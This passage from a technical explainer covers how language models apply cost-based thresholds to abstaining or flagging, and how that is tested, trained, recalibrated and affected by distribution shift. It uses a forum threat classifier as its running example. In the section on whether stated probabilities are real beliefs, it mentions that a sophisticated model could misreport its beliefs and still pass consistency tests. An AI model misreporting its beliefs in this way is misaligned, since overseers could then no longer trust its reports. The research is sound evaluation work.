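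The results also depended on what counted as abstaining. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged the content of each reply. A simpler program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". Under the original rule at the 75% threshold, both methods counted about 13% of replies as abstentions, and the main grader alone counted another 8%. The program found almost no abstentions for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because nearly all of their abstentions lacked such a phrase in the first sentence.

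Switching graders reversed one of Moon's findings. With the main grader, models answered 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, but with the program, they answered 3 points less often. The main grader's result is more credible because, on a random sample of 240 replies, it matched hand-checked labels 97% of the time, while the program matched them 84% of the time.

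The forum's testers would face the same problem if a model wrote that a message "may be worrying" without saying whether to flag it. Asking for a fixed label avoids this, but Moon's results show that changing the reply format can also greatly change the decisions. Testers should therefore use the same format as the live system.

### Separating shifted beliefs from ignored beliefs

When a model lets through a message it should have flagged, it may have lowered its probability estimate after reading the costs, or kept the estimate but failed to act on it. Yamin and colleagues measure these failures separately in their study of coherent decision-making.

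The researchers first show the model only the evidence and ask for a probability. They do this five times and call the average the reference belief, p_E. In a new conversation, the model sees the same evidence along with the costs, and states a new probability, p′, with its decision. The two measures are:

- Belief distortion error is the average of |p′ − p_E|, or how far the model's probability moves once it knows the costs.
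- Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that differ from what the costs require at p′.

Suppose the forum's model first gives a message a 30% chance of being a threat, then lowers this to 15% after reading the costs and lets the message through. The model has made no decision error, because 15% is below the threshold, but its belief has moved by 15 points. If it had kept its estimate at 30% and let the message through, it would have made a decision error without any distortion. A tester needs both measures, since a model could avoid every decision error by changing its probability to justify whatever it was going to do. Wang and colleagues' policy consistency also compares decisions with stated confidence, so it can't detect this on its own.

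Some movement is just noise, because models sampled at random give slightly different probabilities each time. If σ_C is the standard deviation of the probability stated with a decision and σ_A that of a single earlier estimate, the average distance to expect from noise alone is

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

If both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, the noise is about 8.7 points. The researchers subtract the square of the noise from the square of the measured distortion and take the square root, so a measured distortion of 20 points leaves √(20² − 8.7²), or about 18 points, to explain.

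One study tested six open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases, including loan defaults, tumours and machine failures. It used five pairs of error costs, which gave thresholds ranging from 9% to 91%. Each problem came in eight versions with the same threshold, among them an insurance purchase, a bet and a plain statement of how much worse one error was.

Without special training or room to reason, every model contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions. Larger models were barely better. Reasoning before deciding reduced the error rate to 5–8% for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B, but the smaller models still erred in 15–50% of their decisions, even when the prompt included worked examples.

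The costs also shifted the probabilities the models assigned. Adjusted for noise, the shift was 16 to 24 percentage points without reasoning, and 10 to 27 with reasoning or worked examples. A shift of that size could move the probability for a forum message from 30% to below the 20% threshold.

The researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences of about the same length, such as one stating how many minutes an intervention takes. Without reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. The best result with reasoning or worked examples was 87%.

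### Comparing declared costs with inferred costs

One can infer error costs from a model's decisions and use them to measure how far the model moved towards the declared rule. The mirror and coherence tests in Liu and colleagues' diabetes study did not measure this.

In the study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues inferred each model's cost ratios before and after the prompt declared a set of costs. The ratios usually moved in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. With high reasoning, GPT-5 was the most likely of the four models to come close to the target, defined as moving 80% to 120% of the way to it. Its ratios still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings, and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

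The researchers then checked whether the costs the models had adopted explained how much the declared costs improved their decisions. Predictions that assumed the models had adopted the declared costs exactly correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. Predictions based on the costs the models had actually adopted correlated at 0.91. Most of the gap between expected and actual improvement therefore came from models adopting the wrong costs, rather than from decisions that no costs could explain.

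### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these methods for the forum's model:

1. Ask for the probability separately, in a conversation that mentions no costs or actions, and average at least five answers. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, one answer will put a message with a true average of 25% below the 20% threshold about 31% of the time. An average of five will do so about 13% of the time.

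2. Include many messages near the threshold. Suppose the model gives 960 of 1,000 ordinary messages a probability below 20%, 25 a probability between 20% and 50%, and 15 a higher one. A model that ignores the costs and flags only above 50% would still follow the rule on 97.5% of them. On a test set split evenly between messages at 5–20% and messages at 20–50%, it would follow the rule only half the time. The tester still needs a random sample to estimate the total cost of errors in normal use.

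3. Vary the costs, and swap them so that a needless flag is sometimes the worse error. Yamin and colleagues' five cost pairs do both. It also helps to avoid thresholds that are round numbers. In Moon's test with a threshold of 75%, the SmolLM3 checkpoints stated a confidence of exactly 75% on 32% to 75% of questions, which left many ties. Costs of 19 and 81 would put the forum's threshold at 19%.

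4. Reword the rule several times and report every version, not just the best one. Of the 20 paraphrases that Kumaran and colleagues tried on Gemma, only 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should always have abstained.

5. Run the same messages without the rule, to find the model's default operating point, and again with equal costs. If the rule comes with an instruction about how to reply, test that instruction alone as well. The tester should also leave out one cost to see whether the model notices.

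6. Repeat each decision. When Moon sampled five decisions per question at a 75% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of questions. For OLMo 2 the figure was 82%. A decision that changes from one run to the next is a different problem from one that is consistently wrong.

7. Report needless flags and wrongly passed messages separately, as judged by the rule, along with the extra expected cost of each. In the six-message example, this would show one error in each direction, with extra costs of 5 and 10.

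With 200 messages, five cost pairs, four wordings and five repetitions, this test takes 20,000 decisions. The decisions aren't independent, because the same 200 messages appear throughout, so margins of error should come from resampling whole messages, as Moon did with questions. The owners should also decide beforehand how much extra cost they will accept, so they aren't tempted to choose a standard the model happens to meet.

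### Is the stated probability the model's real belief?

The main objection to any such test is that a model's stated probability may have little to do with how it decides. A model could then appear to break its rule while correctly applying it to a hidden estimate, or its decisions could match the rule by coincidence.

Moon's data contain examples of both problems. With a threshold of 75%, the decisions of the final version of Tulu 3 agreed with its stated confidence 96% of the time, compared with 34% for OLMo 3. But Tulu 3's stated confidence was at least 90% on almost every question, and it answered almost all of them, so the agreement was nearly automatic. OLMo 3's stated confidence was usually high too, but it declined most questions. Although OLMo 3 seemed far less compliant, it made better decisions under the scoring rule, losing 0.23 points per question compared with 0.48 for Tulu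 3.

Random noise in the stated probabilities is a smaller concern than systematic error. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median inferred cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Systematic error is harder to rule out, because a decision to flag can result from either a high probability or a high cost for a miss.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a model's stated probabilities could be its real beliefs, without assuming anything about its error costs. Their first test checks whether the model's decisions contain information that the probabilities leave out. Suppose the forum's model gives each of 100 messages a 30% chance of being a threat and flags half of them. If 45% of the flagged messages are threats and only 15% of the others are, the model evidently used information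 that its stated 30% left out.

The test covered GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, each on four sets of medical cases. All 16 combinations failed. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the stated probability left out a modest amount of information. Knowing the decision as well reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% to 6% on average. For Llama 4 Scout the reduction was 15%. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't solve the problem.

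The second test checks whether a model moves towards treating the illness as present as its stated probability rises. It clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the evidence was weaker in 6. In the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever, the model violated the pattern. The tests suggest that a strong model's stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to its decisions. The researchers acknowledge that passing them wouldn't prove the probability is genuine, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

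One can check for reversals, or check that decisions move in opposite directions when the costs are swapped, without asking the model to state a probability. Both checks assume that the model's beliefs do not change when the costs do. The distortion that Yamin and colleagues measured in small models makes that assumption doubtful, although their measurement also relies on stated probabilities.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change its confidence directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. They estimated that about 67% of the effect on abstention came from confidence shifting between the real answers and the abstention option, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% is less informative than it seems because their confidence measure includes the probability of the abstention option itself, which largely determines whether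 the model abstains. Still, such experiments don't depend on self-reported numbers.

If the owners have labelled messages, they can also ignore the model's beliefs and add up the cost of its actual errors. The total shows whether the system is good enough to use, but not why it fails. All 12 of Moon's checkpoints scored worse at the 75% threshold than a model that always abstained. But they were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer, so the scores alone can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to follow the rule.

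The remedy depends on which tests the model fails. If its decisions often switch in the wrong direction as the costs change, no fixed belief could justify them, and the owners shouldn't let the model apply the rule by itself. If its decisions respond sensibly to the costs but disagree with its stated probabilities, the probabilities may be wrong, and the owners should check them against labelled messages before applying an external threshold to them.

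## Can a model be made to follow the rule?

Developers can train a model to follow its declared rule, or they can take a probability from the model and apply the rule in code. Code is more dependable when the model gives a usable probability, because it applies the same cut-off every time. Training can make a model follow its rule much more closely, but the improvement often shrinks when the prompt states the rule in an unfamiliar way.

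### Training a model on its own beliefs

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on example prompts paired with the responses they want, adjusting its weights to make such responses more likely. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the small models whose decisions had contradicted their stated probabilities a quarter to a half of the time.

The researchers built each training response from the model's reference belief, its average estimate before it saw any costs. They calculated which action the costs require at that probability, then trained the model to give both the probability and the action. If the forum's model had put a message at 30%, the training response under costs of 20 and 80 would be "30%, flag", even if the message was harmless. This method needs no correct labels, but it can't make the model's probabilities more accurate.

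The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. Each prompt gave one of the five pairs of error costs but never the threshold. The eight versions of each problem, or framings, fall into four classes:

- paying for protection, as an intervention or as insurance
- offsetting a risk with a bet or a trade
- choosing between a certain payment and one that depends on the event (two versions)
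- comparing ratios, either of the costs of errors or of the rewards for correct actions

To test whether the models had learned the rule itself, the researchers kept five of the 20 domains out of all training. They also left two of the eight framings out of each training run. In half of the runs, those two were a whole class of framings, so the model was trained on nothing similar.

One version of the training, which used direct answers containing only a probability and an action, reduced decision errors for every model in every test. For five of the six models, the error rate on new domains was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. New framings were harder, and when training had left out a whole class of them, the models still contradicted their stated probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions.

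The other version trained the models to reason step by step about the costs before choosing. Three of the larger models, Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B, then made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar framings. But asking these models to reason, without any training, had already reduced their error rates to 5–8%. On classes of framing missing from the training, both Qwen models and the mid-sized Gemma did worse than before they were trained. A developer who can let a capable model reason therefore has little to gain from this training, and may lose accuracy if users state their costs in varied ways.

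Training also made the models' probabilities more stable. Stating the costs shifted them by 16–24 points before direct training and by 2–12 points after it. New framings added at most 2 points to this shift, while new domains doubled or tripled it. It therefore makes sense to train on the subject matter the model will handle as well as on the wording of the rule it will receive.

### When a cost is missing

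The same researchers also trained models for their test with missing costs. Half of the cases included both error costs, and the rest lacked one or both. The correct response to an incomplete case was to state a probability, say which cost was missing and make no decision.

After direct training, the smallest Gemma model correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 85% of cases, and every other model did so in at least 93%. After step-by-step training, the models did so in only 59% to 93% of cases. But the directly trained models did less well on the decisions themselves. In 12% to 27% of complete cases, their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities.

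Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models in a routed system. A directly trained model acts as a gate. If a cost is missing, the gate identifies it and stops. Otherwise it passes the original case to a second model, trained only on complete cases with step-by-step answers. The second model makes its own estimate without access to the gate's, and it erred in 2% to 18% of the cases it received. For five of the six base models, the routed system handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly, more than the gate model alone. With the smallest Gemma, it did slightly worse.

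The forum wouldn't need such a gate, because its error costs are the same for every message and the owners can check the prompt once. A gate is more useful for an assistant that helps many people with different decisions, some of whom will forget to state their error costs.

### Penalising wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model tries to answer a question without an example response to imitate, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, which trains with the same scoring as RiskEval: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The penalty then shapes the model's weights instead of only appearing in its prompt.

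Five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each trained for a different penalty, were tested on 2,538 difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Penalty in training (λ) | Probability needed | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
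| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers by almost half and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 also cut wrong answers by almost half, but it reduced correct answers by 19 points. That is roughly what the rule requires, because about 88% of the answers the model stopped giving in that last step were correct, which is below the 91% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10.

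However, the training penalty doesn't determine exactly how cautious a model becomes. When both models are scored with a penalty of 2, the one trained with that penalty gets about 74 points per 100 questions, while the one trained with a penalty of 1 gets about 75.

The models mostly declined problems they were likely to get wrong. The model trained without a penalty correctly answered only 34% of the problems that the penalty-1 model usually declined, compared with 88% of all problems.

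Penalties can't give a model knowledge it lacks. As the training penalty for wrong answers rose from 0 to 5, a smaller model's accuracy on the medical exam questions it answered rose from 50% to 87%, but at a penalty of 5 it answered only 7% of the questions. The training produced this effect. Before training, telling the same model that it would lose 5 points instead of 1 for a wrong answer slightly lowered its abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%.

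Users can also undo this caution by asking again. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a penalty-1 model up to 64 attempts at each logic puzzle, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong ones rose from about 3% to about 7%. They present repeated asking as a useful way to get more answers, and it is if the extra errors are acceptable.

### Can one model follow every penalty?

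Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and owners who revise their error costs need a new model. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH, drawing the penalty at random from the same five values and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

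The arithmetic suggests why. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is

P(correct) − 3.6 × P(wrong),

which is exactly what it would earn if the penalty were always 3.6. A model can therefore earn a decent reward without using the penalty in the prompt at all. It improves on that only if training happens to discover that different penalties call for different behaviour. A model with one fixed penalty has nothing of the sort to discover.

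Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an even clearer failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, stating a random threshold between 0% and 100% in each prompt and setting the penalty to match. The trained model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, including 0%, where it should always have answered.

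*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces that failure to a step in GRPO, the training algorithm Wu and colleagues used. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model answers wrongly in four of eight attempts and declines to answer in the other four. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a 50% threshold and 9 points at a 90% threshold. After the division, each wrong answer counts as −1 and each refusal as +1 at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It has an effect only when the attempts at a question include correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, which was rare.

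The researchers left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, because the largest penalties would otherwise dominate. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, since it multiplies every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number. Averaged over eight tests, their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer about 19% of questions at a stated threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

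A single model can learn to respond to a stated threshold, although 81% is short of 90%. The shortfall was largest where the model lacked knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the two models tested had accuracy 37 to 38 points below the stated threshold on average. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, would have scored better by declining every question in that set.

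The explanation fits the result from Wu and colleagues better than the one from Mohamadi and colleagues, who used a version of the algorithm that already omits the division. Their single model may have needed more training. It trained for 150 steps, while the later method ran for nearly 600 and didn't begin to treat a 90% threshold differently from lower ones until about halfway through.

### Collapse into constant abstention

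When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty to 20 on their logic puzzles, the model ended up declining every one. Even with a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles during one phase of training, though that rate later fell to about 10%.

Declining everything is sometimes the right policy. With a penalty of 10, the medical model declined 99.6% of questions. No version of it had exceeded 87% accuracy on the questions it answered, so it had few answers that could meet the 91% threshold. On the puzzles, declining everything would have been the wrong policy. The penalty-10 model was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered and would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20, while the model trained for that penalty earned nothing.

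In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. If a model answers with probability a, the reward's push on the decision to answer is proportional to a × (1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. Once the model declines nearly everything, neither the reward nor the penalty can readily bring it back.

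The collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average and the questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer. Because the signal is shared, discouraging bad answers suppresses good ones too. The proof covers a simplified version of that decision, and its assumptions don't hold for ordinary language models. But in experiments, within ten training steps, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters stopped answering questions they could still solve, though the larger one eventually recovered.

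This failure is easy to overlook because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on the training curve. Developers should track the share of questions answered as well as the reward.

### Training the confidence instead of the decision

Che and colleagues recommend training a model to answer every question and state its confidence, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. That way, training cannot reward the model for refusing to answer.

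Wu and colleagues had already done this after their first method failed. A model that states a confidence of p receives a reward of 2p − p² if its answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being correct is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Wu and colleagues derived this reward by averaging a scoring rule for answering and declining over all possible thresholds, so one model can serve all users, however they weigh a wrong answer against no answer.

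On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the small trained model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, up from 72% before training. GPT-5, which was only prompted for its confidence, scored 71%. The small model's calibration error fell from 63 percentage points to 18, and it solved slightly more problems than a copy trained with the usual reward. GPT-5 still solved far more problems, 68% against 40%, and had a slightly lower calibration error.

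The model only partly transferred what it had learned about confidence in mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, it ranked correct answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%, but its calibration error was still 46 points.

A threshold on trained confidence may also work less well than fixed-penalty training when the penalty for errors is high. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two on MATH, using a similar method to train the confidence. With a penalty of 1, fixed-penalty training scored 1.5 points more per 100 questions. With a penalty of 10, it scored 18.6 points more, because it produced far more correct answers (63% against 43%) and almost the same number of wrong ones.

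Part of that gap may come from the model stating its confidence in coarse steps. Thresholds of 67% and 83% gave almost identical results, so the model rarely stated a confidence in between. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a model trained with the same kind of reward used only multiples of 10%. If a model never states a confidence between 90% and 100%, a threshold of 91% rejects every answer it puts at 90%, many of which may be right. In that study, training the 30-billion-parameter model to make the decision directly gave a better overall score than applying a threshold to its stated confidence, but the smaller model scored worse with direct training.

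### Recalibrating the probability

Developers who can't retrain a model can still recalibrate its probabilities before applying a threshold. This addresses the overconfidence that kept RiskEval's scores on the hardest questions below zero even when code applied the rule.

Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose the forum's developers label 400 messages, 100 at each of four scores.

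| Model's score | Share that are threats | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% | 21% |
| 90% | 18% | 21% |
| 99% | 60% | 60% |

The second and third shares are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both the average share. In general, it considers only values that never decrease as the score rises, and picks the ones closest to the observed outcomes by squared error. After recalibration, the forum's 20% threshold flags messages with a score of 70% or more. Before, it would also have flagged every message scored at 50%, of which only one in twenty is a threat.

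Moon applied it to the models' P(True) scores for their own answers. The test used 500 of the short factual questions from the main experiment and the same 12 checkpoints. Moon split the questions into five parts and recalibrated the scores in each part with labels from the other four, so that no question's own label affected its probability. Code then returned the model's answer if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold.

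The table compares this with letting the model decide whether to answer, using a prompt that allows only an answer or "I abstain". The gain is the average score per question minus the threshold, which is the score for declining a question under the open-rubric scoring.

| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Accuracy | Gain | Answered, code decides | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
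| 50% | 7% | 82% | 0.025 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 0.008 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

When code applied the rule, coverage fell as the threshold rose. At 50%, the code's gain was clearly larger than the other method's for all 12 checkpoints. At 75% the difference could have been due to chance, and at 90% neither method did noticeably better than declining everything. Moon found no clear evidence that the code picked better questions to answer. The code's advantage at 50% more likely came from answering many more questions.

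Code with perfect information about which answers were correct would have gained 0.237 at the 50% threshold and 0.119 at 75%. The real system achieved about two-fifths of the first gain and a tenth of the second. It fell short because P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, and no choice of cut-off can fix that.

Recalibration needed few labels. For the final version of OLMo 3, Moon fitted the recalibration on separate training questions and scored the decisions at a 75% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. Without recalibration, decisions based on P(True) lost 0.89 points per question. Recalibrating with 100 labelled questions reduced the loss to 0.04, while using 200 produced a gain of 0.02 and using all 2,540 produced a gain of 0.04.

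The forum would need more than 200 labels, because 200 random messages would include only about four threats. Rather than label more messages at random, its developers could label extra high-scoring ones. This wouldn't distort the result, because the method estimates how often messages with a given score are threats, and that rate doesn't depend on how many of them the developers label.

### A trained threshold that depended on the wording

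Moon also used the recalibrated probabilities to train OLMo 3 to apply a threshold itself. In the training examples, the model answered when the probability was above the stated threshold and declined otherwise. The examples used 2,276 trivia questions and thresholds of 50% and 90%.

The trained model didn't follow thresholds that weren't in its training data. It answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% and did no better than if it had declined every question. The choice of training examples may explain some of this. At a threshold of 90%, the target was an answer for only 3.3% of the training questions and a refusal for the rest.

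Then Moon added one sentence to the prompt: "Keep your reply to a few words." At the 75% threshold, the share of questions the model answered rose from 1% to at least 93%. A product team might easily add such a line to make replies fit on a phone, without suspecting that it would make the model much less cautious.

Training the model with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% helped with the first problem. The new version answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Reversals between thresholds fell from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. Among thresholds it had not been trained on, the model did better than declining everything at 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. But the request for brevity still made it answer 93% of the questions.

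These results come mostly from one model. When Moon repeated the two-threshold training on Qwen2.5-7B, the model gained 0.09 points per question at the unseen threshold of 75%, whereas the untrained version had lost 0.05. The results of supervised fine-tuning on stated confidence also varied by model. Moon found that it worked on Qwen, but two of the three OLMo versions came to state 29% for almost every answer. A developer can't assume that a training method that worked on one model will work on another, even one of the same size.

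### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Labels | Access to the model | Queries per case in use | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the model's own beliefs | None | Weights | One, or up to two with routing | Nothing strict |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty | About 4,000 to 80,000 questions with known answers | Weights, and a new model for each penalty | One | Nothing strict |
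| Reinforcement learning of stated confidence, with a threshold in code | About 17,000 questions with known answers | Weights | One | Every decision fits the rule at the stated confidence |
| Threshold in code on a recalibrated probability | A few hundred or more, from cases like those in use | A probability | One for a classifier, more if the model must check its own answer | Every decision fits the rule at the recalibrated probability |

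The guarantees in the last two rows concern only the rule. On the forum, raising the cost of a miss could never make the system let through a message it would previously have flagged. But the owners could still lose by following the rule if the probabilities were wrong. Conformal risk control can add a limit on one kind of error, but it requires more labels and has its own assumptions.

The best choice for the forum is to recalibrate the model's probability and apply the 20% cut-off in code. The owners can then change the error costs in a minute, and a request for shorter replies can't alter the cut-off, although it might still change the scores. If the scores rank messages badly, the developers can train the model to produce better scores and keep the rest of the system.

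Training the model to make the decision itself makes more sense where code can't easily step in, as when an assistant must decide many times within one long reply whether it is sure enough to state a fact. If errors there are serious and likely to remain so, the MATH results favour training with a single high penalty for errors over stating that penalty in the prompt.

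## Does the rule still work when the inputs change?

The forum's 20% threshold stays correct as long as its error costs stay the same, but distribution shift can make the classifier's probabilities wrong. The fix depends on what has changed.

If the owners widen their definition of a threat, the old scores estimate the wrong thing, and the developers need labels that follow the new definition. Changes in the messages are harder to notice, and some are much easier to correct than others.

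### When only the base rate changes

Suppose the developers trained the classifier during a feud, when 20% of messages were threats, and the share has since fallen to 5%. Threats and harmless messages each look the same as before, so this is label shift. The classifier still gives one message a 30% chance of being a threat, which is now too high.

The correction is easiest in odds. As in the ROC example, a message's odds of being a threat are the base-rate odds multiplied by its likelihood ratio, which hasn't changed because each class looks the same as before. Therefore

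new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

The base-rate odds have fallen from 20/80, or 0.25, to 5/95, or about 0.053, so the forum should multiply every message's odds by 0.21. A score of 30% means odds of 0.43, which become 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The forum should have flagged this message during the feud but should now let it through, because the expected cost is 18.3 for flagging it and 6.6 for letting it through.

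Applying the correction to every score has the same effect as raising the cut-off on the old scores from 20% to about 54%. Without the correction, the forum would hold back every message with an old score between those two values, although each now has less than a 20% chance of being a threat. If threats become more common, the uncorrected scores are too low. When the base rate rises from 2% to 6%, a message with an old score of 8% has a true probability of about 21%, so the forum should hold it back.

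Developers can sometimes estimate the new base rate without labelling anything. Suppose the system flags 90% of threats and 10% of harmless messages. It would flag 26% of all messages if 20% were threats, and 14% if 5% were. So if the share of flagged messages drops from 26% to 14%, the base rate has probably fallen from 20% to 5%. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 method called BBSE, which uses a classifier's error rates in this way to detect and correct label shift.

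But the same drop would occur if threats were still as common and the system now caught only 30% of them because people had switched to new slang. The correction would then lower every score, even though many were already too low. Before applying it, developers should label some recent messages to check that the threats still look the same.

### Confident mistakes on new kinds of input

Suppose the classifier gives messages in the new slang a score of 3%, when 60% of them are threats. The owners chose a low threshold to avoid misses, but it doesn't help here, because a score of 3% marks a message as clearly ordinary. Moderators won't catch these messages either, since with a review cost of 10 the system sends them only messages above 12.5%. To lower the threshold to 3%, the owners would have to pretend that a miss was about eight times as bad as they think it is. They would then also hold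 back every ordinary message that scored above 3%.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. Later researchers cite it as evidence that calibration gets worse when the data change.

Saeed and colleagues found the same problem in language models that choose from a numbered list of options, where the probability of each number is the score for that option. They compared two models on four reference tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and on different tasks. The table shows the results before any fine-tuning.

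| Task | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reference tasks | 73% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.08 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.35 | 71% | 0.26 |
| Bank customers' requests, 77 options | 18% | 0.47 | 55% | 0.40 |
| Financial news on Twitter, 20 options | 28% | 0.58 | 60% | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning on the reference tasks and rescaling the probabilities reduced the smaller model's average calibration error on shifted data from 0.289 to 0.087, and the larger model's from 0.182 to 0.078. But on the banking and Twitter tasks, the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were still wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

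The researchers also removed the correct option from some lists, leaving only wrong answers. With a threshold meant to keep errors below 10%, the smaller model still answered about 64% of these questions and the larger one about 83%. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the larger one was usually better calibrated, so the leading models may do better. But the larger model did worse on the incomplete lists, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

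### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real classifier falls short of ideal abstention. An ideal system would decide all the cases it gets right before any that it gets wrong. If its accuracy on all cases is a, and it decides a share c of them, its accuracy on those would be

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

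The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy the system achieves at the same coverage. For example, the image classifier that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested was right 93.5% of the time, so with ideal abstention it could have classified 93.5% of the images without a mistake. But when it classified only 89.7% of them, it got 2.6% of those wrong, a gap of 2.6 percentage points.

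Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources. Some cases are impossible to predict from the input, so even the best classifier makes mistakes on them. The model may be too simple for the task. Its confidence scores may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test set adds random error to the measurement. The last source combines imperfect training with distribution shift.

Temperature scaling, a popular way to recalibrate a model, barely changes how the model ranks cases. It divides all the model's raw class scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. In a two-class task like the forum's, this can't change which of two messages scores higher. With more classes, it can reorder some cases, but usually only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks that sort images into 100 classes, and it improved the networks' calibration but left the gap almost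 unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

Temperature scaling still helps the forum, because a 20% threshold needs calibrated probabilities. But if a coded threat scores lower than a joke, no rescaling that preserves their order will let the forum catch the threat without also flagging the joke.

Developers can test whether a better order is possible by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model predicts them more accurately than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence scores leave out information about which cases are likely to be wrong. Only the methods that reordered cases, including the five-network average, produced models that could reliably predict their own errors.

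The researchers studied shift using photographs with increasingly severe digital corruption and a cancer detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital than the training images. The gap widened on both, and it grew as the photographs became more corrupted. The classifiers became "over-confidently wrong", so abstaining no longer reliably removed the hard cases.

The gap counts all errors as equally bad, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that it would need a more general version if some errors were worse than others. As a rough start, the forum's owners could measure the gap separately for messages the system flags and those it lets through, since a confident mistake in the second group is four times as bad.

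### Scores that rank cases better

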